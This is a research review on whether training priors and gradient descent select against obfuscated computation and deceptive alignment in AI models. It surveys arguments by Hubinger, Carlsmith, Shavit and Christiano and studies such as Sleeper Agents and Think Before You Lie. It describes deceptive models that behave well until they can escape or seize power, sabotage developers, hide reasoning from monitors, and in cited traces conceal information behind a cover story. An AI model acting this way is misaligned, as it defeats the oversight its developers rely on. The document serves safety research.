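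In one experiment, researchers built a network by hand that computes the parity of all its input bits as a tree of exclusive-ors. They then added random noise to its weights and trained it on up to 100 million random inputs. Training repaired the network when the noise was small, but with more noise the network never learned parity. When the researchers fixed the unused connections at zero, so that training only had to find the other weights, the network recovered from more noise but still failed from ordinary random starting weights. The results were similar for inputs of 16 to 128 bits.

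Nye and Saxe's second test used the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. A single layer can compute it for n inputs with n² connections. The fast Fourier transform gets the same result from several layers with two connections per unit, so for 32 inputs it needs about 320 connections instead of 1,024. To rule out as many other explanations for failure as they could, they used a linear network, trained it with the exact gradient, as if the data were infinite, and penalized the sizes of the weights to encourage sparse solutions. Training still found the fast version only when the initial weights were close to it. From other starting points it ended in dense solutions, whose error rose as soon as any connections were removed.

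The Fourier result is more useful for understanding priors, because training did not find the sparse network even though it can compute the same function as the dense one and scored better on the training objective. Shaw and colleagues found the same pattern with description length. Only the network that started from a hand-built solution ended with one that had a short description.

Later work has qualified the parity result. The statistical-query argument does not apply to the parity of *all* the input bits, because that is a single known function. Whether a network can learn it depends on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent learns it efficiently if every starting weight is randomly +1 or −1. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents the network from learning it efficiently. Intuitively,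 when all the weights have the same size, a unit's total depends only on how many bits match the signs of its weights, and that count determines the parity. When the weights are unequal, the total also depends on which bits match, so the count is harder to recover from it.

The same function can be easy or infeasible to learn depending on the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Its shortest program and smallest circuit are the same in both cases, so no prior over functions based only on program length, running time or gate count can account for the difference.

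### Solutions whose parts pay off early

If training needs a signal at every stage, it should favour solutions it can assemble from separately useful parts. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) develops this idea. Suppose one solution has two parts of ten parameters each, and each part lowers the error on its own. A second solution also has 20 parameters, but it lowers the error only when all of them are right. If each parameter had only two possible values, finding the two parts one after the other would take at most 2 × 2^10 (about 2,000) guesses, while finding the second solution could take 2^20 (about a million).

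The two solutions in this example have the same size, so a prior on size would not favour either. The low-hanging fruit account predicts that training will often find the first kind of solution even when it is larger. Training could produce a hundred rough heuristics that each help a little instead of one compact algorithm, even though the algorithm has a shorter description and uses fewer gates.

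The post compares its account with a prior on circuit depth, since both favour parts that work side by side. They differ on long computations. Once training has found some useful parts, it can add steps that build on their outputs, one after another, provided each step lowers the error. This could produce a very deep algorithm, which a prior on depth would penalize. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior differs even more, since it mostly penalizes length.

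#### Two mechanisms for one task

The account also predicts that a network will learn several solutions to the same task if they are about equally hard to find. To test this, the researchers overlaid handwritten digits with patterns so that the digit and the pattern in each image had the same label. Either was enough to classify the image, and the network learned to use both at comparable rates.

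They then moved the trained weights in directions that kept one mechanism working and disabled the other. The error of the whole network rose, although they had expected it to stay flat because the remaining mechanism could classify images on its own. They attribute the rise to the two mechanisms failing on different images. If each mechanism gives the correct label with certainty for 90% of images and assigns equal probability to ten labels for the rest, its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the failures are independent, both mechanisms fail on only 1% of images, and the loss with both working is about 0.023.

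This slope matters for learning because, if one mechanism alone minimized the error, no gradient would remain to develop the other.

It also makes the experiment weaker evidence against a description-length prior than it appears. In the example, the second mechanism saves about 0.3 bits per image, or 18,000 bits over 60,000 training images. A learner that minimised the total description length of the network and labels would also keep this mechanism unless describing it took more than 18,000 bits. A sharper test would need two mechanisms that are both always right.

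The researchers also found several mechanisms in a network trained on modular addition, each based on a different frequency. These mostly appeared one after another, but often two or three appeared at nearly the same time. According to the post, a purely greedy search would make such pairs unlikely. In the parity experiments, the gradient contained the useful signal long before the error improved, so an early benefit is easy to miss for someone who watches only the error.

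### Why encrypted code offers no early payoff

A plain program usually improves piece by piece. A network that translates text, for example, gets better as soon as it learns one more word. Suppose a solution has ten parts of 20 bits each, and each part helps without the others. Even blind guessing would find all ten in about 10 million attempts, compared with about 2^200 if no part helped until all ten were in place.

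Suppose the network has to store the same program in encrypted form. With a typical block cipher, one wrong bit in a block of 128 turns the whole block into noise when the network decrypts it. Getting 127 bits right is no better than getting none right, so finding even one useful block could take 2^128 guesses. The network also needs a working decryption routine, and neither the routine nor the encrypted code is useful without the other.

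Errors do less damage in some ciphers than in others. A stream cipher combines each bit of the program with one bit of a key-dependent sequence, so a wrong bit in the encrypted code damages only one bit of the decrypted program. If the decryption routine were already in place, gradient descent could improve the encrypted code almost as easily as plain code. But gradient descent would first have to build the routine without any reward, and the key would still be in the weights for an inspector to find.

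Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the key, but it seems to make the program harder for gradient descent to find. Known methods use fresh randomness each time, so if two programs differ by one instruction, their obfuscated versions generally differ almost everywhere. A network that contained an obfuscated program could hardly reach the obfuscated version of a slightly better one through small changes to its weights. There is also no obvious gradual route from a plain program to an obfuscated one, because a half-obfuscated program would probably give wrong answers, and a fully obfuscated one gives the same answers as the original with more overhead.

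#### Ciphers as learning problems

The plateau in the parity experiments is a reason for caution here, since training can progress steadily while the error stays flat. But that progress relied on correlations between the labels and simple functions of the input, which cipher designers try to remove. If a cipher is secure, no efficient method, including gradient descent, can learn from examples to predict the outputs for an unknown key much better than by guessing.

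Weakened ciphers show the limits of what gradient descent can find. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a network to recognise pairs of messages encrypted with Speck32/64, a cipher that normally has 22 rounds of scrambling, whose originals differed in a chosen way. *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (Shafran, Malach and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network outperformed classical methods on versions with five to eight rounds, and helped recover the key for 11 rounds in an estimated 2^38 steps instead of 2^46. Other researchers have trained networks to break small instances of the lattice problem behind much modern cryptography. The first attempts worked only when the secret had three or four non-zero entries, much like a sparse parity. Researchers still dispute whether these attacks can outperform classical ones.

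The same difficulty applies to functions that are hard to analyse even without obfuscation. A circuit-size prior would hardly prevent a large network from computing SHA-256, but gradient descent would have almost no signal to follow if the training data contained only inputs and finished hashes. Including the intermediate results would provide that signal. In the parity task, if the data gave the running parity after each relevant bit, every step would be an exclusive-or of two bits, which networks learn easily. Text that works through a hash step by step could likewise teach a model to compute one, though the model would be learning a public algorithm from a plain description.

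### What gradient descent can do in principle

Several theorems seem to contradict this. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that gradient descent can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, if it uses one example at a time and the network starts with suitable weights. In constructions of this kind, the starting weights encode a circuit that runs the learning algorithm. The circuit's units operate where their response is flat, so the gradient leaves the circuit's weights unchanged. A few other weights serve as memory.

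Abbe and Sandon do not expect ordinary training to achieve universal learning. They believe that gradient descent cannot learn parities in a feasible time from random starting weights, and in their experiment a network fitted its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. In the 2018 version of their work, they call the starting weights required for universal learning "unpractical".

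Shafran and colleagues prove a related result for gradients averaged over the whole dataset. Their method recovers the individual examples from the averages:

1. Choose a random function M that sends every input to one of a limited number of values, and choose one value z.
2. Define a model that outputs w · (x, 1) if M(x) = z, and 0 otherwise, with all the weights w starting at zero. Only examples with M(x) = z then affect the gradient.
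3. Use the loss (2 + y) · ŷ, where ŷ is the model's output and y is the correct label, 0 or 1. If exactly one example matches, the gradient is (2 + y) · (x, 1), divided by the number of examples. Its last entry reveals y, and dividing by 2 + y then reveals x.
4. If several examples match, the last entry is too large, and the method ignores that result.

To do this with gradient descent alone, the construction gives every step its own M, z and set of weights, all fixed in advance, and adds a "clock" that makes each step use the next unused set. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, and a 1% chance of missing any, this takes about 184,000 steps and 19 million parameters. The learning rate is −1,000, so the procedure performs gradient ascent on the loss.

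When this process finishes, the weights contain a copy of the training data. A separate algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination for parity, then learns from this copy. The theorem therefore shows that averaging preserves the information in the examples, but not that gradient descent on a standard loss would find the solution. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not reflect common practice, and leave open whether it would work with a standard loss or noisy gradients.

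Shafran and colleagues describe 2021 work showing that gradient descent with large batches can match any efficient learner if its arithmetic is precise enough, but that at low precision, noise limits it to what statistical-query algorithms can do. Under these theorems, a network could learn an obfuscated program, but someone would have to design its starting weights for that purpose.

### Whether the plain version is as easy to find

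Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has argued that if training did find an obfuscated solution, a similar search could find the plain one. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), he described ARC's plan to detect when a model predicts a good-looking outcome for an abnormal reason, such as someone tampering with a camera. A reader on the Alignment Forum asked whether an efficient algorithm could take any model and produce a program that distinguishes normal from abnormal reasons for its predictions.

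Christiano replied that this was implausible in general because the model might be an obfuscated circuit. He still thought the problem was manageable, because the de-obfuscated version should be no harder to find than the obfuscated one, so gradient descent could find either. He proposed giving the algorithm extra information that is no harder to learn than the model itself, but added that this formulation was not exactly right.

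ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a fuller version of the argument. If an explanation of a model needs no more parameters than the model does, developers could search for both in parallel. With random or exhaustive search, finding the explanation would take no longer than finding the model. For a search that makes small random changes and keeps the improvements, the argument works only if each change to the model requires no more than an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thinks gradient descent is harder to analyse, but that the argument can probably be extended to it.

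For random search, the argument holds even though a program can have many obfuscated versions. If an obfuscator makes R random choices, the penalty for S bits of obfuscated code falls from S to S − R bits. But versions of different functions must differ, so if 2^n plain programs each compute a different function, S must be at least n + R, and the penalty is at least n bits. Random bits are therefore at least as likely to give the plain program as one of its obfuscated versions, if the plain program's code is n bits long.

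The assumption that a smaller solution is no harder to find is weak for gradient descent. Nye and Saxe's networks learned dense versions of the Fourier transform rather than the sparse one. Training could likewise find a large, tangled solution even when a small, clear one would do the same job. The tangled solution could be very hard to read, though it would not have the guarantees of cryptographic obfuscation.

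#### When the search never contains the plain program

Suppose the starting weights encode a learner that first works out a plain program and then obfuscates it. The plain version exists at some point during training, so developers who saved the network's internal states could recover it. This case fits Christiano's argument well.

If the training data repeat the text of an obfuscated program that someone else wrote, gradient descent can learn to copy it piece by piece, because each character the network memorises improves its predictions. Copying therefore avoids the early-payoff problem. If the network also learned to run the program, it would have an obfuscated component whose plain version never appeared in training. Recovering the plain version from the code would require breaking the obfuscation. A parallel search could instead try to learn the function from its outputs, but a secure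 cipher would prevent this if the program encrypts messages with a hidden key. The same applies if someone places the obfuscated program in the starting weights.

Christiano's argument is therefore most convincing when training discovers a function by itself, and fails when training copies code that someone has already obfuscated. Even in the first case, it rests on a conjecture about how hard explanations are to find. ARC gives an example in which an explanation can be larger than the model. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, fit into perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in its behaviour may require a particular pattern of 250 cells. For this case, ARC suggests using as much computation to search for patterns as the model uses to simulate the grid.

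Christiano's hardest test case is an old check for prime numbers. Fermat's test raises a number a to the power n and checks whether the result and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every a, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561. Mathematicians found efficient tests that separate the two cases only in the 1970s, more than three centuries after Fermat, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the original test. Gradient descent might similarly learn a simple test without finding the more complex one needed to tell why a number passed, even if nobody obfuscated anything.

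## Arguments about whether deception costs too much to be selected

Deceptive alignment, like obfuscation, seems to add work that the task does not require. A model that shares its developers' goal can simply pursue it, while a deceptive model also has to work out that doing the task well serves a different goal. A prior that penalizes this extra work should favour the honest model. But the honest model's goal may take longer to describe, so a prior that penalizes description length could favour the deceptive one.

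Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches for plans or answers that do well by some goal. Training depends only on how the model behaves, so the model's goal can differ from the one its developers intended.

### A short goal that leads to good behaviour

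Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives the argument that a description-length prior favours deception:

1. Some very short programs are powerful optimisers. They combine a simple goal with a general method of pursuing goals, and rely on plenty of computing time.
2. For a complex enough task, the shortest program that does well is probably one of these optimisers.
3. Many of them would benefit if training selected them, for example because they could pursue their own goals later. They would therefore do well in training whatever those goals are.
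4. Most goals, and especially most very simple ones, are not what the developers want, so the shortest successful program is unlikely to be aligned.

The program's goal can be short because the program only has to contain the means to derive good behaviour, not a description of it.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* assesses this argument. Hubinger's version assumes that the honest and deceptive models have the same world knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their goals. The comparison then depends on how much shorter the deceptive model's goal can be.

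If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the total. A deceptive model also needs these concepts to represent what its developers reward, so it can save parameters only on the part that picks out one concept as its goal. Picking out one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, Carlsmith puts the saving at no more than about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

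A saving of 50 bits is tiny as a share of the network, but under a description-length prior it makes the deceptive model about 10^15 times likelier than an honest one that fits the data equally well. Whether the saving matters therefore depends on how closely training follows such a prior. Under Musat's formula for looped networks, adding 50 bits to a billion-bit program adds fewer than two non-zero weights. The random starting weights could easily have a larger effect than that on which model emerges from training.

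Carlsmith also points out that if training selected strongly for the simplest goal, a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, and most accounts of deceptive alignment assume a goal with some connection to the training tasks.

### The extra computation that deception needs

Hubinger gives the opposing argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Honest and deceptive models both have to plan how to do the task, but a deceptive model also spends time deducing that it should do the task at all. Carlsmith divides the additional reasoning into three kinds:

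- deciding to do well in training for the sake of a later goal;
- checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power, without falling into a trap that the developers have set;
- optionally, sabotaging the developers' work in the meantime and covering it up.

He thinks the decision could be easy for a capable model. Checking whether an opportunity is real could take considerable effort if developers monitor the model closely and stage false ones. Sabotage is harder still, but a model can avoid that effort by behaving well until a real opportunity comes.

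Hubinger doubts that a time penalty would rule out deception, partly because a model with memory can store its conclusion about what the developers want. Looking this up takes much less time than deriving it again. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up space much as a goal does, which reduces the deceptive model's advantage in description length. Gradient descent might also keep the conclusion "do well in training" and discard the goal that led to it, so that the model would no longer be deceptive. Whether the model has an opportunity to act on its goal is harder to store, because circumstances change.

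A usable speed prior also has to penalize description length. Hubinger points out that the honest model must then save enough running time to make up for its longer description, and that it is hard to know whether it does.

The effect also depends on whether running time is capped or penalized on average. Suppose training limits a model to 1,000 steps per input, and an easy task takes 400. The model can then use the other 600 steps to reason about deception without penalty. A penalty on the average number of steps would count against this reasoning on every input, but an ordinary network has only the fixed limit.

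Hubinger's post also discusses a similar argument about honest answers. Suppose developers train part of a model to report information the model holds internally. That part could become a direct translator, which reads the answer from the model's internal computation, or a human imitator, which predicts what a human would say. Christiano and colleagues at ARC hoped that a time penalty would favour the translator, because it can reuse computation the model has already done, while the imitator has to simulate a human's whole understanding of the situation to answer even one question. Hubinger considers this argument fragile. It works only if the prior favours the translator over every other way of producing the answers, and the translator may have a much longer description than the imitator. A prior that includes a length penalty could therefore favour the imitator, just as it could favour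 a deceptive model.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

Yonadav Shavit tried to settle the trade-off in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, the 2022 post that treats the exchange rate between time and length as an unknown. He compares three simplified programs, all with the same planning ability:

| Program | What it stores | What it works out for each task |
|---|---|---|
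| Honest | A routine that identifies the goal of the current task | How to achieve that goal |
| Slow deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | What the developers want, why to provide it for now, and how |
| Fast deceptive | Its own goal, the honest program's routine, and a check for whether training is over | The result of the check, then how to achieve the task's goal |

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so no combination of length and speed penalties favours it. The slow deceptive program can be shorter than the honest one, but it takes longer to run. Its chances of being selected depend on whether storing a fact or deriving it again each time incurs the larger penalty.

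Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program's routine takes 10,000 bits, the deceptive program's own goal takes 100, and the deceptive program needs a million extra steps per task to derive what the developers want. The deceptive program saves 9,900 bits. If the penalty on time is proportional to the number of steps, it scores better only if one bit counts for more than about 101 steps. If Carlsmith is right that the saving is only about 50 bits, one bit would have to count for more than 20,000 steps.

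With a logarithmic penalty on time, the deceptive program easily scores better, because adding a million steps to a billion-step run raises Levin's Kt by only 0.0014 bits. Shavit's conclusion therefore holds only if the penalty on time is much heavier than Levin's or Schmidhuber's.

Shavit thinks real training supplies a penalty on computation time. Developers have limited computing budgets, so letting a model think for longer on each task means training it on fewer tasks. Chips gain more from doing work in parallel than from running each step faster. Longer planning also brings diminishing returns. Shavit cites Jones (2021), who found that in simple board games, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins only about two-thirds of the time. Shavit suggests that developers choose the strongest time penalty that still lets the model do its task well.

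These are reasons for developers to limit running time, but a limit does not by itself favor models that finish early. Models with halting heads ran nearly as many passes as they could unless developers added a strong penalty, and an ordinary network cannot finish early.

One commenter objected that a capable planner would work out what the developers want while planning anyway, so deriving it would take almost no additional time. Shavit replied that an honest program could then use the same shortcut, storing the instruction "find out what this environment rewards and do it" instead of the 10,000-bit routine. The commenter answered that "I want X" is still a shorter instruction, although this depends on the language. If so, the two programs differ by only a few bits and a few steps.

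Shavit limits his claim to deception that arises because the prior favours it. He does not rule out a model becoming deceptive early in training and staying that way. His argument also does not cover models that pursue the wrong goal openly, such as his commenters' example of a model that guards diamonds and learns to fool the cameras because its training rewards what the cameras show.

### How large the two costs are

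Carlsmith roughly compares the computation deception uses with the parameters a simpler goal saves. In his example, a network has 1,000 layers and can carry out just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the model spends ten steps deciding to deceive, and makes no progress on the task during them, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He would be surprised if that saving outweighed the extra computation, which is a thousand times larger as a share.

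The verdict changes if a prior counts absolute amounts. Suppose the honest model uses a trillion operations per input, and the deceptive model uses 0.1% more but has a goal 50 bits shorter:

| Measure | Change for the deceptive model | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Program length (K) | 50 bits less | Deceptive |
| Length + log₂ of time (Kt) | about 50 bits less | Deceptive |
| Twice the length + log₂ of time (Schmidhuber's Speed Prior) | about 100 bits less | Deceptive |
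| Length + time (KT) | about 1 billion more | Honest |
| Number of gates, if each operation needs its own | about 1 billion more | Honest |

The first three rows assume that the model's general planning ability can handle the deceptive reasoning without extra code. If the reasoning needed even 51 bits of its own code, program length would favour the honest model too. Carlsmith notes that additional reasoning may take additional parameters as well as time.

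His figure of 0.1% may also be too high. A network does not run faster if it skips ten steps, so using them for deception is a disadvantage only if the network could have used them for something better. The deceptive reasoning could also happen in parallel with the work on the task. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of large language models mostly refine the current prediction, which suggests that some models have steps to spare.

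Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably hurts a deceptive model more than the simpler goal helps it, but that both effects could be negligible next to factors such as the length of the scratchpad that developers give a model or the point at which they stop training. He also suggests, without giving it much weight, that a model that cares directly about its task might learn more useful heuristics than a deceptive one. Similarly, someone who loves stacking bricks may develop better habits for it than someone who does it only for a distant reward.

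### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

A prior on circuit size doesn't require choosing how to weigh running time against description length, because the number of gates in a circuit limits both. If any simple prior rules out deception, this one looks like the best candidate.

Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, meaning a reasoner with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals. He suspected that it can't, because if part of the circuit works out whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could have the answer "yes" built in. This would also prevent the circuit from ever deciding otherwise. He did not think the question had much direct practical importance, since almost all realistic training strongly favors simplicity, for example because networks share weights, but he hoped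 that answering it would produce useful concepts.

#### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger answered in 2019 with an argument that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. He starts from two assumptions. There is a collection of tasks for which the smallest circuit that does well on average is a learner, which searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs it. In at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. The construction turns the collection into a single task:

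1. Combine the possible situations of all the tasks, keeping situations from different tasks distinct.
2. Start each run by choosing one of the tasks at random, with equal probability, and placing the circuit in one of that task's usual starting situations.
3. Keep the actions, rewards and consequences of each task as they were, with no way to pass from one task to another.
4. Require the same score as before.

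A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score over the original tasks:

V\*(π) = average of V_T(π) over all tasks T

Here π is the circuit's policy, V_T is its expected reward on task T, and V\* is its expected reward on the combined task. The same circuits therefore reach the required score in both cases, so the smallest circuit is also the same. By assumption, this circuit is the learner, and it behaves deceptively when the run begins in the bad task. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

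#### Why a small circuit might contain a search

An alternative to a learner is a circuit with the right policy for every task built in. Hubinger argues that such a circuit grows with the number of tasks, while a learner stays the same size. Suppose each built-in policy needs 10,000 gates. A learner that tries 1,000 policies of this size on 100 examples each needs about a billion gates, because a circuit cannot reuse gates in a loop. The learner is smaller only if there are more than 100,000 tasks and the built-in policies have nothing in common that lets them share gates.

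A program can store a huge lookup table and read only the entry it needs, so adding entries hardly increases its running time. A circuit needs gates for every entry, so a penalty on gates could favour a learner where a penalty on running time alone would favour the table.

The learner may be deceptive because a fast search for an algorithm tends to find short algorithms, which are easy to specify, rather than the fastest ones. This preference can be strong. The FAST procedure behind Schmidhuber's Speed Prior halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit, so it finds a program before one that is 20 bits longer, even if the longer one runs 500,000 times faster. A penalty on the size of the whole circuit could therefore produce an inner search that prefers short programs, and the argument that short programs tend to be deceptive would apply to the programs it finds.

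The outer penalty still has some influence, since the circuit also has to contain the gates that run the chosen program. But the penalty does not make the inner search look for small circuits. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee, and leaves it unsolved.

#### Objections to the construction

A reader pointed out that the proof uses neither facts about deception nor the assumption that the circuit performs a search, so it works for any property. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks has some property in one of them, then so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a collection of one. The question of whether the smallest circuit can have the property is therefore the same for a collection of tasks as for a single task, and the construction does not answer it. Hubinger agreed that the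 proof is more general, but said that the story about search makes its assumptions plausible.

The construction works equally well whether the search is for the fewest gates, the smallest weight norm or the shortest program, because the combined task always has the same best solution as the collection.

The main dispute is whether a search would ever be the smallest solution. A commenter argued that developers train networks to recognise images only because they do not know how to write the program directly, and that the direct program would be faster if they could find it. The requirement that removes the question "Should I predict well?" should then also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger's counterexample was finding the minimum of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, because there are so many such functions that gradient descent is probably faster than any stored set of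 answers. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would not work for unlimited inputs, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat a general search.

Daemons are also hard to define precisely. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose actions include random errors. The smallest circuit that predicts well enough would leave out the errors, so it would pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the agent does. This circuit contains more optimisation than the task requires, but nobody would call this a fault of the preference for small circuits.

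Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, but he did not give up on penalizing computation. In the construction, the inner search causes the problem, not the search for small circuits. If developers had a safe search method that worked as well as the alternatives, and the people judging the model's forecasts understood why it was safer, those people would put more trust in forecasts made with it. Training would then reward the model for using the safe method internally too. Christiano said it was unclear whether this would work for methods that penalize computation.

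### Whether these priors apply to neural networks

In an online exchange in early 2024, a critic told Hubinger that Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors do not apply to neural network training. The critic argued that training searches over the parameters of one circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than over programs or circuits of different sizes, and that research on how real networks generalise is a better guide. Hubinger replied that restricting the formalisms to algorithms of a fixed size is trivially easy, and that he usually does so. The critic then asked how Solomonoff's prior could work if all programs had the same length.

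In Bushnaq's construction, short programs still get more weight among strings of equal length, because the bits they leave unused can take any values. Hubinger is therefore right about length, but the same argument does not apply to time, because a program gets no extra weight for finishing early.

The theorems on weights also show that these priors can still matter when a network's structure is fixed. If training favours small weights, it favours something close to small circuits in Jacot's residual networks and short programs in Musat's looped ones. In an ordinary network, ten extra steps of deceptive reasoning would need their own weights in ten layers, so a preference for small weights would partly penalise the extra time. The simplicity argument for deception would be strongest in a looped network, where the reasoning could use the same weights as other planning.

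However, the theorems are too coarse to settle the dispute. The models in question differ by about 50 bits of description or 0.1% of computation, far less than the gaps in Jacot's and Musat's bounds at realistic sizes. Both theorems also concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. The critic's conclusion is too strong, but no known result shows which of two models this similar would be selected.

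Hubinger has largely stopped looking for a theoretical answer. In the same exchange, he said that he no longer thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment, and that he was more optimistic about experiments. AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) discusses experiments in which developers deliberately create misaligned models and study whether they can remove the misalignment. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

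Such experiments resemble the ungrokking test because they start with an unwanted mechanism and test whether further training removes it. The result suggests that any penalty on the mechanism was too weak to eliminate it in that amount of training. It does not show that ordinary training would produce the mechanism.

### Deception compared with obfuscation

The same form of argument applies to deception and to obfuscation: the unwanted feature uses resources, training penalizes their use, and so training should select a model without it. This works only if the feature costs more than training tolerates. Using Carlsmith's estimates for deception, and an overhead of 1,000 times for obfuscation, the costs are very different:

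| Cost | Deciding to deceive | Obfuscating the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gates or operations | 0.1% of the original | 999 times the original |
| Extra log₂ of running time | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits |
| Program length | up to 50 bits shorter | up to about 800,000 bits longer |

In a network of fixed size, deception would leave 99.9% of the computation for the task, while full obfuscation would leave 0.1%. Training could easily be too imprecise to select against deception for using 0.1% of the computation, but it could hardly fail to select against obfuscation for using 99.9%.

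A deceptive model might obfuscate only its deceptive reasoning. If that reasoning is 0.1% of the model's computation and obfuscation makes it 1,000 times slower, it will take about as much computation as everything else the model does. A preference for small circuits may therefore do more to discourage cryptographic protection of deceptive reasoning than to discourage the reasoning itself. A hidden trigger is an exception, because a check based on SHA-256 takes about 125,000 gates, far fewer than the billion extra operations in the deception example. However, gradient descent has no obvious way to find such a check.

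A prior over functions might distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. The two agree during training but behave differently later, so they compute different functions, and one may have a smaller circuit or a larger volume of weight space than the other. Such a prior cannot distinguish a plain program from its obfuscated version, because both compute the same function.

Gradient descent also seems more likely to find deception than obfuscation. A half-finished obfuscated program is probably useless, but partial reasoning about what the developers want could improve the behaviour of a model with the wrong goals. Training could then gradually strengthen this reasoning.

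If a deceptive model contained obfuscated reasoning, it would be hard to simplify. Christiano noted that this blocks the most natural way to prove that small circuits are free of daemons, which is to construct a smaller circuit from any given daemon. No efficient procedure can do this for an obfuscated daemon. A smaller circuit may still exist, in which case a perfect circuit-size prior would favour it, but gradient descent might never find it.

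### Whether deception takes visible steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so researchers can check the text for whether deception takes more reasoning than honesty. If it does, models should be more honest when they have to answer without those steps.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Think Before You Lie*. They gave language models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. The models preferred honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and more often when they first reasoned for up to 64 sentences. Longer reasoning generally made them more honest.

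The researchers then had another model read the reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predict the choice. It was right for about 97% of the traces that led to honest choices but only about 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. The traces do carry some information about the choice, although Yuan and colleagues call the lower figure no better than chance. If each figure is the share of its group that the model classified correctly, it predicted deception for about 53% of the deceptive traces and only 3% of the honest ones. The remaining deceptive choices followed reasoning that looked like the reasoning before an honest choice.

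Deceptive answers were also less stable. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal states (its activations) turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues infer that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of activation space, and that reasoning tends to move the model out of them. The size of these regions within one trained model is not direct evidence of how much weight space deceptive models occupy.

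The experiment measures a choice between two given options. A long-term plan to mislead developers might take more reasoning, but the experiment still counts against the assumption that deception always needs additional visible steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one trace in which a model openly planned to hide information from the user and prepared a cover story. In another, the model described the concealment as offering "a different perspective" and never acknowledged hiding anything.

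*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a mathematical model of when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about how to obtain reward. It treats such reasoning as necessary for deceptive alignment. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes this reasoning or does not, and training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common. Reasoning about reward can become dominant because it works better from the start or because it improves faster with practice. If it has an initial advantage and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, training on more varied tasks makes it more likely to become dominant, even if it was very rare at first.

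This model omits time penalties, including penalties on the length of the reasoning. A commenter asked for a penalty term, arguing that training should not select for reasoning about reward if it only adds to the work of doing the task. Another questioned whether deceptive alignment needs explicit reasoning about reward, since a network with the wrong goal might behave well because that is a good general strategy. The model's predictions come from equations and simulations, and nobody has tested them by training networks under these conditions.

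In practice, a penalty on length might not remove a short deceptive step. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to reason more briefly, using a fixed limit, a target length or a reward for being shorter than other attempts. They then added cues to the models' inputs, such as a user's opinion or a claim about what most doctors believe. Acknowledging a cue's influence may take only a sentence, and the models kept doing so at about the same rate as before training, except when it had shortened their reasoning very heavily.

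A decision to deceive could be just as short. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 20-token sentence increases the expected net reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.2 percentage points.
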